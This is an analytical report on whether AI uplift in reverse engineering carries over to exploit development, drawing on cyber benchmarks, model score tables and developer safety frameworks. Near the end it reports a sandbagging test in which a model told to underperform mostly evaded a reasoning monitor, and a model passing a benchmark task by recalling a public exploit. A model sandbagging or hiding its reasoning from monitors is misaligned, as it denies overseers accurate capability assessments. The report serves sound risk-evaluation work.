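RAND's trial tested attacks but did not measure reverse engineering separately, and the malware studies included no attacks. An evaluator who wants to know how much AI helps people develop exploits might use the malware results, since malware studies are easier to run. Whether that works depends on how much malware analysis and exploit development have in common.

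### Two positions

One position is that help with understanding a binary is also help with exploiting it, because analysts must determine what a binary does before they can reason about its vulnerabilities or exploits. Spence and colleagues state that premise in the SRE-Bench paper. They also cite a US government catalogue in which 46.5% of the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited come from vendors that do not release source code. An attacker who wants to find a new flaw in such a vendor's product usually has to reverse-engineer it.

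The other position is that reverse engineering and exploit development are distinct skills, which evaluators should measure separately. Spence and colleagues hold this view too. They left exploit development out of SRE-Bench because it would have mixed an agent's reverse-engineering ability with "its separate cybersecurity skill".

The same paper can contain both views because a step can be necessary without being the hardest one. In an example with invented numbers, AI raises from 50% to 90% the share of novices who understand a program well enough to attack it, but gives no help after that.

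| Share who can build an exploit once they understand the program | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 72% | 32 points |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 2 points |

AI makes success 1.8 times as likely in both rows, but the gain in percentage points is 16 times as large in the first row as in the second. A malware study could supply the 50% and the 90%, but not the 80% or the 5%, and how much the help matters depends on those. The time saved also depends on the rest of the job. If understanding takes two days of a ten-day job, an AI that halves that time shortens the job by 10%.

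### Two exploit-development benchmarks

SRE-Bench cites two exploit-development benchmarks from May 2026. One of them, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), contains 898 known vulnerabilities in real software: 520 from open-source programs and libraries, 193 from the Linux kernel and 185 from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code without permission, and must prove that the exploit works by retrieving a secret. Another AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw, and there is no partial credit.

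| Model | Successful exploits, out of 898 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% |

The models ran with safeguards disabled, and the target programs ran without their standard defences. Turning those defences on lowered success rates substantially but not to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6, so it evidently stopped early on many tasks, and its score may understate its ability.

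*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used only 41 vulnerabilities, all in V8, but kept every defence on and recorded how far each agent got. It divided exploitation into 16 steps that software can check. The agent again has the source code, along with the official fix for the flaw, and may take up to 300 turns. The table counts a vulnerability at a given stage if the model reached that stage in any of three attempts.

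| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Completed an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 completed one exploit in a separate test with OpenAI's Codex software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results.

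Reaching the flawed code is mostly a matter of reading and understanding, and all nine models could do it almost every time. Only Mythos Preview regularly built a full exploit. Lee and Brumley say that triggering a crash and building a full exploit are different capabilities, which demand different skills from human experts. Their results support that distinction for models, but they did not test people.

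Neither benchmark tests the first position directly, because an agent with the source code does not have to recover it. Reverse engineering and exploit development may still require overlapping skills. Wang and colleagues argue that exploitation requires precise reasoning about what a program does at the level of machine instructions and memory, which is also the level at which reverse engineers work.

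### How the same models rank

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes later ExploitGym scores for three models that were also tested on SRE-Bench without safeguards. The SRE-Bench figures are success rates per attempt.

| Model | SRE-Bench, all tasks | SRE-Bench, malware only | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 88.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 20.3% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 8.2% | 30.4% |

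Astra has the highest score in every column. Sol and Mythos 5.1 scored nearly the same on reverse engineering overall and on exploit development, but Sol scored about two and a half times as high on malware. An evaluator with only the malware scores would have greatly underestimated Mythos 5.1 at exploit development relative to Sol.

Three models are far too few to establish a relationship. Even if the two skills were unrelated, the models would rank in the same order on both tests one time in six. The test conditions also differed. OpenAI removed ExploitGym's six-hour time limit for its own models, though it reports that this had little effect. SRE-Bench's malware task is also unusual because one mistake in a cleanup tool can reduce the score to zero, while one mistake would rarely make an analyst's written report worthless.

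The percentages cannot show whether a skill carries over. Every SRE-Bench program has a reference solution that earns full marks, but some vulnerabilities in an exploit benchmark may be impossible to exploit fully. Sol solved only 31.5% of graded binaries in the public test despite its strong record on source code, which Spence and colleagues take as a sign that success in source-code security does not necessarily carry over to binaries. However, Sol scored 30.3% on ExploitGym, where it had the source code. Without knowing the tests' relative difficulty, nobody can tell from these scores which skill is weaker.

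Claude Opus 4.8 scored about as well as the ten best people on the two small binaries in Doria and colleagues' study, but it completed only two exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench. The ExploitBench target, V8, is an enormous, heavily defended program, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as skill. Even so, the results show that expert-level scores on small binaries are not evidence of expert-level exploit development.

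SRE-Bench, the two exploit benchmarks and OpenAI's announcement do not report a correlation between reverse-engineering and exploit-development scores. None of the human trials discussed so far gave the same people both a malware task and an exploit task. Basque and colleagues came closest, since their participants had to understand a program and explain how to get past its protections, but this was a single task with a single score.

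A strong correlation across models between reverse-engineering and exploit-development scores would also be weaker evidence of carryover than it seems. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so their reverse-engineering scores would probably correlate with their mathematics scores too, but that would not show that helping someone reverse-engineer a program also helps them with mathematics.

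### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 provides more evidence that these skills do not always go together. It reports two tests, both run without safeguards. In one, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, models looked for new flaws in about 830 open-source targets and tried to exploit them. In the other, they received known crashes in Firefox 147 and made 250 attempts to turn them into exploits.

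| Test and result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets: at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets: top score | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets |
| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The difference between 4 and 13 top scores is small enough that chance might explain much of it. The Firefox gap is much larger, but it is weaker evidence about finding flaws because the models already had the crashes. Both tests show that two models can perform almost equally in the early stages and very differently in the final one.

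The research group Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for Mythos Preview. It finds a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but considers the practical gain in finding them unclear, partly because existing tests of that skill had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

Training choices may be one reason for the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the model's weaker exploit development as deliberate. If developers can hold back one skill while related ones improve, a relationship between skills measured on today's models may not hold for later ones.

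Although Opus 5 was weaker at exploit development, AISI found that an early version performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks. It completed one of the simulations in eight of ten attempts. Exploit development is therefore an imperfect guide to performance in the rest of an attack, as reverse engineering is to exploit development.

### Irregular's offensive tests

Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security, ran the same tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its largest suite, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware. The challenges have no planted flaws, so a model may have to discover a new one. The next table compares the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with the same two models' scores on reverse engineering and on other exploit tests.

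| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's score divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: reverse engineering | 55.8% | 88.0% | 1.6 |
| ExploitGym: exploiting known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real systems | 15% | 38% | 2.5 |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |

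The model that was better at reverse engineering was also better at most offensive tasks, as the first position predicts. But the ratios run from 1.0 to 2.5, so an evaluator could not have predicted the size of the other gains from the gain in reverse engineering. Evading detection barely improved. On the short tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, Sol was already close to the maximum score, which limits how large that ratio can be.

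CyScenarioBench includes monitoring that responds to the attacker, which RAND's challenges lacked. Anthropic says it helps assess whether a model could give a novice meaningful uplift. The benchmark has simulated employees but no human participants, so any conclusion about novices must be inferred from what the agent does on its own.

Irregular's difficulty labels poorly predicted how well the models did. Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither solved any in the top category, and Irregular reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

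One of Irregular's three case studies supports the first position. In it, the agent Astra reverse-engineered parts of a phone's system software, which led it to a previously unknown flaw in how the phone protects text messages, and it built a working exploit for that flaw. The other two case studies, on a database and a browser component, do not mention reverse engineering, and the database is open source. Irregular withholds the technical details because some of the flaws may still exist in products people use.

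Older results are harder to interpret. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' success rate on its hardest private tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Those tasks combine reverse engineering, cryptography and exploit development, and a model succeeds only if it completes the whole task. The rise could have come from improvement in any of these skills, or from better agent software, which Irregular lists among the causes.

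### A report and a working exploit

An incomplete malware analysis report can still be useful, so graders can award points for each correct fact. But an exploit either works or doesn't, so partial credit can make a model or a person look much closer to a working exploit than they are.

Anthropic's ExploitBench results show how large this effect can be. The table gives the share of possible steps each model completed across three attempts combined, and the number of full exploits in all 410 attempts.

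| Model | Steps completed | Full exploits | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 | 32% |
| Opus 5 | 70% | 99 | 24% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 31% | 0 | 0% |

Opus 4.8 completed more than half as many steps as Opus 5, but Opus 5 produced about 50 times as many exploits. OpenAI lists Opus 5's ExploitBench score as 70%, so the 78.5% it gives for Sol is probably also a share of steps rather than of vulnerabilities exploited. These results measure exploit development only. The same reasoning strongly suggests, but doesn't show, that a large gain in the marks people earn for malware reports could overstate the gain in working exploits.

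A malware study that scores a single answer could also err the other way and understate what AI adds to exploit development, because an exploit's outcome is clear. As with SRE-Bench, an analyst with four conflicting answers may not know which one is correct, but an attacker with a private copy of the target can try all four exploits and keep the one that works. Extra attempts then help the attacker more than the analyst. This too is an argument from the nature of the tasks.

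### The cost of being partly right or wrong

If an analyst finds the addresses of malware's control servers but cannot explain its encryption, the security team can still block those addresses. But a novice with half an exploit usually has nothing to use, although an expert might be able to finish it. Using partial understanding of malware to estimate how much AI helps with exploit development is therefore likely to overstate the benefit to novices. RAND's results are consistent with this, because novices gained most on the opening questions and almost nobody completed the harder exercises. However, RAND did not compare the value of a partial attack with the value of a partial malware report.

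Mistakes also have different consequences in malware analysis and exploit development. A false statement in a malware report can waste defenders' time, as invented flaws did for some participants in Basque and colleagues' trial. An attacker who tests a bad exploit on a private copy loses only some time and model fees. A malware study that deducts points for errors, or counts the time people spend checking for them, may therefore understate how useful an unreliable model is to an attacker. This difference shrinks if the attacker has to experiment on a live system, where a failed attempt might alert the defenders. None of the studies measured the consequences of errors for both defenders and attackers.

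### Who counts as an expert

An experienced malware analyst may be a beginner at exploit development. Only one of the 16 people Votipka and colleagues interviewed did both malware analysis and vulnerability hunting, though a sample this small gives only a rough idea of how common the combination is.

In Basque and colleagues' trial, novices gained much more from AI than experts did. A malware analyst who turned to exploit development might gain as a novice does, in which case the small benefit measured for experts in their own speciality would underestimate the analyst's gain. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it fails if the new task is so hard that the analyst cannot finish it even with AI.

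Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench gives times or success rates for people working on the same tasks. The closest thing to a human comparison is a prize that Lee and Brumley mention. For each vulnerability in ExploitBench, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, so three attempts at all 41 vulnerabilities came to roughly $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 it exploited, which is about a seventh of the prize. But the prize doesn't measure how long the work takes, and it has to be large enough to attract people who know that someone else may win.

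### When the model refuses

AI companies restrict exploit development more tightly than most defensive work. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, a use it describes as "more commonly used offensively". SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also blocks exploit generation, and that its own apps send blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. If that model answered, it would be far less capable than Opus 5 at developing exploits, since it succeeded in only two of 410 attempts.

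OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra at its launch made a similar distinction. The model could help with secure code review and patching but would refuse to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for approved defenders in the following weeks and named malware analysis among the uses.

An estimate from malware analysis is therefore likely to overstate how much a public model would help an ordinary user develop an exploit. The estimate would not need correcting for refusals if the user had an unrestricted model. The companies' rules are documented, but no study has measured how often the same model refuses the same work when it is described as defensive and when it is described as offensive.

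In SRE-Bench's public test, Astra produced gradable results on most of the malware binaries, where the task was to clean up an infection, but on none of the games. This may be because the malware tasks had a defensive purpose, but the programs and tasks also differed in many other ways. Spence and colleagues note that none of these tasks involved exploitation.

Safeguards can also distort comparisons between studies. Participants in RAND's trial used models that could refuse requests, while ExploitGym's main results come from models with safeguards disabled. Comparing a malware trial run with safeguards on to an exploit benchmark run with them off would make AI look more capable at exploit development than it is for most users.

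### Recruiting people and publishing tasks

Malware studies can recruit students because the work is legal, useful and easy to contain. RAND showed that researchers can also recruit people for practice attacks, so ethics does not rule out a trial of exploit development, but it does affect who takes part and what they attempt. Volunteers work for a few hours on a target that is safe to attack, while a real attacker may spend months on a valuable one. A short study could understate what a persistent attacker would achieve with AI, or overstate it if the safe target is much easier than a real one. Neither possibility has been tested, since no trial has compared volunteers with attackers.

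Publishing the tasks is also a problem if they use real software, because an agent working on them may discover a new way to attack it. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers. Spence and colleagues wrote all of SRE-Bench's programs themselves, partly to avoid putting real systems at risk, so an agent that succeeds learns nothing that could harm a real user.

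ExploitBench, whose code is public, limits the danger by including only flaws that developers have already fixed. But the flaws, the fixes and even working exploits may then appear in models' training data. OpenAI acknowledges this concern and built a newer test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39.0% on the newer set.

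Memorization is only one possible explanation for that drop. The newer test also covers complete releases of Chrome, some of its vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit fully, and its score counts only full exploits. The higher figure could still badly mislead an evaluator who checks a malware-based estimate against a published exploit benchmark. Private benchmarks such as SRE-Bench and CyScenarioBench reduce that risk.

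## How AI developers use these results in risk decisions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs, and they test new models before release. Reverse-engineering scores are part of the evidence, and how much they count depends on what each company treats as dangerous. OpenAI looks at what a model can attack on its own, while Google DeepMind looks at how much cheaper a model makes an attack. In its published summaries, Anthropic mainly compares each new model with earlier ones.

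### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the top level for cybersecurity, if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

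Both conditions describe what the model does by itself rather than uplift, so a trial of people with and without AI could not show whether a model had met them. This fits one of the two dangers OpenAI considers, that a model takes harmful action nobody authorised, because there is then no user for the AI to help. For the other danger, a malicious user, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack requires, but it publishes no figures for those reductions.

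OpenAI rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical because the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on its own. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and in September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the same conclusion for both models OpenAI released in November.

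Six automated tests informed the September decision. Only SRE-Bench requires a model to work from binaries alone, since the other five supply source code or use open-source targets. OpenAI does not say what SRE-Bench score would count towards Critical.

The strongest evidence came from tests on real software that OpenAI's experts supervised. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws, and could use up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the job). It produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the tested version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It produced a working exploit for the core of an operating system within 12 hours.

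Astra had the source code and a disassembler in both cases, so these results did not require it to work without source code. The experts were not allowed to offer ideas, although OpenAI notes that people normally direct such research. The tests therefore did not cover a person and a model working together, which an uplift trial would measure.

Irregular's results seem to conflict with these, because its testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests may have used different standards of "hardened", and Irregular's ran without internet access while OpenAI's allowed it. The threshold also leaves room for judgement, because it requires success against "many" systems and OpenAI describes two. Rating the model Critical was still the cautious choice, and later evidence supports it. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)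 describes the simulated company network that both models later defeated, whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in.

OpenAI uses human baselines in biology, where its High threshold concerns help to novices and its reference scores come from experts' results. On one set of virology questions, Astra scored 56%, compared with a reference score of 31%, roughly what the best fifth of 36 virologists achieved. On a test about laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, compared with a reference score of 54% based on the results of 19 scientists with doctorates. The cybersecurity results have no human baseline, so readers can see that Astra beats Sol at reverse engineering but not whether either one beats a professional.

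### Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models for cybersecurity, based on comparisons with its other models. Across Anthropic's internal tests, the two models match or exceed Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 does much better than Opus 5 on nearly everything reported, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In July 2026, Anthropic had similarly compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, which was already on general release, and judged Opus 5 no more capable overall.

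Releasing a new model should add little danger if it can do nothing that an already released model cannot. But similar overall scores can hide large differences in specific abilities. On SRE-Bench, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same total score but very different malware scores. When developers judge each model by comparing it with an earlier one, someone must also have directly assessed the risk of at least one model in the chain. Otherwise, the comparisons show only that the models are similar.

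Anthropic has responded to cyber risk mainly by controlling access. It released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic therefore used the capability results to help decide who could use the model for what, as well as whether to release it.

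Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 treat work on binaries and source code as separate capabilities, and block searching for vulnerabilities in binaries but not in source code. The rationale is that searching binaries is more typical of attackers. This is plausible because a company that owns a program normally has its source code, so someone with only the binary is more likely to be an outsider. However, malware analysts and independent security researchers are outsiders too.

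The exploit tests in Anthropic's summary are poor measures of the capability Anthropic blocks. ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the OSS-Fuzz test and the Firefox test all use software whose source code is public, so a model could do well on all four and be poor at reading binaries, or the reverse. Safeguards can also prevent a capability from being measured. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately left Fable 5 out of its ProgramBench results because the task, rebuilding a compiled program, triggers the model's cyber safeguards. A score for Mythos 5 would be more informative about the underlying model than one for Fable 5.

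### Google DeepMind and the price of an attack

Google DeepMind's approach comes from a framework that Rodriguez and colleagues published in March 2025. They argue that the main danger is a steep drop in the cost of the attack stages that have held attackers back. For instance, specialists can take months to find an unknown flaw. An AI that did most of that work would make the attack possible for people who could never have afforded it.

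To find the stages that matter, they started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical attack patterns. They then looked for bottlenecks in each one, the stages where attackers struggle to progress. They compare the method to how statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. An evaluator could likewise track the price of a basket of attacks as models improve.

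The standard attack model that AI developers use has seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and reverse engineering is not one of them. For a hypothetical attack on a program without public source code, an evaluator therefore has to decide which stage should include reverse engineering and how much effort it takes.

| Part of the work | Without AI | AI makes reverse engineering ten times cheaper | AI halves the cost of the exploit |
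|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying the target | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Reverse-engineering the program | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Finding a flaw and building the exploit | $60,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Carrying out the attack | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $82,000 | $70,000 |

The large improvement in reverse engineering saves less money than the modest one in exploit development. But if AI cut the cost of developing the exploit to a tenth, the total cost would fall to $46,000, and reverse engineering would account for 43% of it. Reverse-engineering results may therefore matter more for this kind of decision as models get better at exploitation.

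Costs are harder to estimate for novices. An expert's cost can be measured by the time reverse engineering takes, but a novice may be unable to do it at all, so there is no sensible figure for the cost before AI. Attackers will also use more of any kind of attack that AI makes cheaper, so a basket based on last year's attacks will understate the change. Rodriguez and colleagues accept this and propose updating the basket continually.

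They also wrote 50 new challenges covering different stages. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12, but none of the 12 hardest. They concluded that the AI of the time helped attackers work faster and at larger scale but did not enable disruptive change. That finding is long out of date, but the method is still in use. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes asking specialists to estimate what each step of several high-impact attacks costs and how far foreseeable AI could reduce it. These estimates are a kind of human baseline, though they come from expert judgement rather than from timing people at work.

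Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, says it added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches the more serious Critical Capability Level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

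Looking for bottlenecks has also spread beyond Google. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and its likely impact, and then to identify the bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, because many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders.

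### Capability scores and real-world risk

A month before Google DeepMind's framework appeared, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the field was measuring the wrong thing. Assessing a risk means working out what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen, and how much damage it would do. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and helps estimate how often it would happen, because attackers prefer tools that work. It does not establish whether attackers would adopt the tested model or what harm would follow.

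In their account, attackers' adoption of AI depends on whether it cuts costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new and how many more people can now attempt it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaints centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent phishing emails and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. Another organisation recorded a sudden fall in March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave out free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what had limited phishing, though they allow that attackers may just have been slow to adopt AI.

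Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. Some scammers are thought to write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a higher fluency score would not show that a model was more useful to them. A reverse-engineering benchmark could mislead in the same way if most attackers reuse exploits that other people have written, because making reverse engineering easier would then change few attacks.

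The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues meets part of this objection. It starts from what attackers have tried to do with AI, and it measures costs, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda also want evaluations to include. It still does not predict how many attackers will use a cheaper method, and developers cannot wait to find out because they have to choose safeguards before release. That number matters less for the worst scenarios OpenAI considers, such as an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, because one attacker would be enough.

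The argument seems stronger as a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of risk than as a reason to ignore the score. The phishing evidence is also from 2023, three years before the National Cyber Security Centre's warning to every organisation.

### From a result to a decision

Rodriguez and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot tell from a model's high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle whether to invest in protecting its binaries, change how it responds to incidents or do nothing. Developers have the same problem when they set safeguards, and how much more they need to know depends on the conclusion they want to draw.

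| Result | Possible conclusion | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts work through malware faster with AI | Restricting the model would set defenders back | The restriction would block that work, and defenders have no equally good alternative |
| Novices understand binaries faster with AI | Attacks become cheaper for novices | Reverse engineering is a large part of the cost, and novices can manage the rest |
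| A model reverse-engineers nearly every test binary | The model is at OpenAI's Critical level | It can also find and exploit flaws in many hardened systems unaided |
| A model does badly on binaries | The model is below the Critical level | It tried its best, and it cannot do enough damage using source code |

The malware studies are most directly useful for judging how much AI helps defenders. A company weighing that benefit needs to know how much time AI saves analysts and how good their reports are, and a well-run trial measures both. The company can use the result without assuming anything about exploit development.

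A cost-based decision compares what the work costs with AI and without it. SRE-Bench reports the cost of running an agent but not how long people take, so an evaluator who used it would have to guess the cost of the human work the agent replaces. Human trials provide both costs, but only for people like the participants, and everyone in Basque and colleagues' trial had at least some training.

High reverse-engineering scores are not enough to show that a model has reached the Critical level, because there is only weak evidence that reverse-engineering skill transfers to exploitation. OpenAI kept Sol below Critical because the model could not complete attacks on hardened targets, even though it solved more than two-thirds of SRE-Bench's binaries at least once. A jump in reverse-engineering scores is still a good reason to run the more expensive tests.

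Low scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI considers its results a lower bound, since better prompts or longer runs might reveal more ability. It also tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught. When OpenAI told the model to fail questions about dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms by choice. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably detect a model that chose to underperform.

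### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI does not disclose the names of the products its experts tested, their detailed configurations or how the exploits worked, because some systems may still be unpatched. It also does not name the affected software in Sandbox Bench, an internal test in which Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke into one. Withholding these details is reasonable while the flaws remain unpatched.

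People outside OpenAI cannot judge how well defended the targets were. This matters because even OpenAI's own experts learned only after Astra's first success that the browser lacked some protections. OpenAI also does not report how many targets it tried or how often Astra failed, so readers cannot tell whether two successes came from two targets or twenty. Without human attempts at the same targets, they also cannot tell how much expert work the model's hours replaced.

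Readers also depend on OpenAI to notice when a score is misleading. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI disclosed this as a sign of contamination, which readers could not have detected from the final score alone.

To check a cost-based judgement, outsiders would instead need the incident records behind the seven attack patterns, to see whether the patterns were chosen fairly, and the specialists' estimates for each step, to see how much the specialists disagreed. A total that depends on one uncertain estimate is much less reliable than one that several experts agree on.

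The AI Security Institute can fill some of these gaps because it tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which gives an outside measurement of what the models can do. Those tests do not show whether the safeguards on the public versions are good enough. OpenAI's leadership relied on an internal report for that judgement, and only a summary of it is public.
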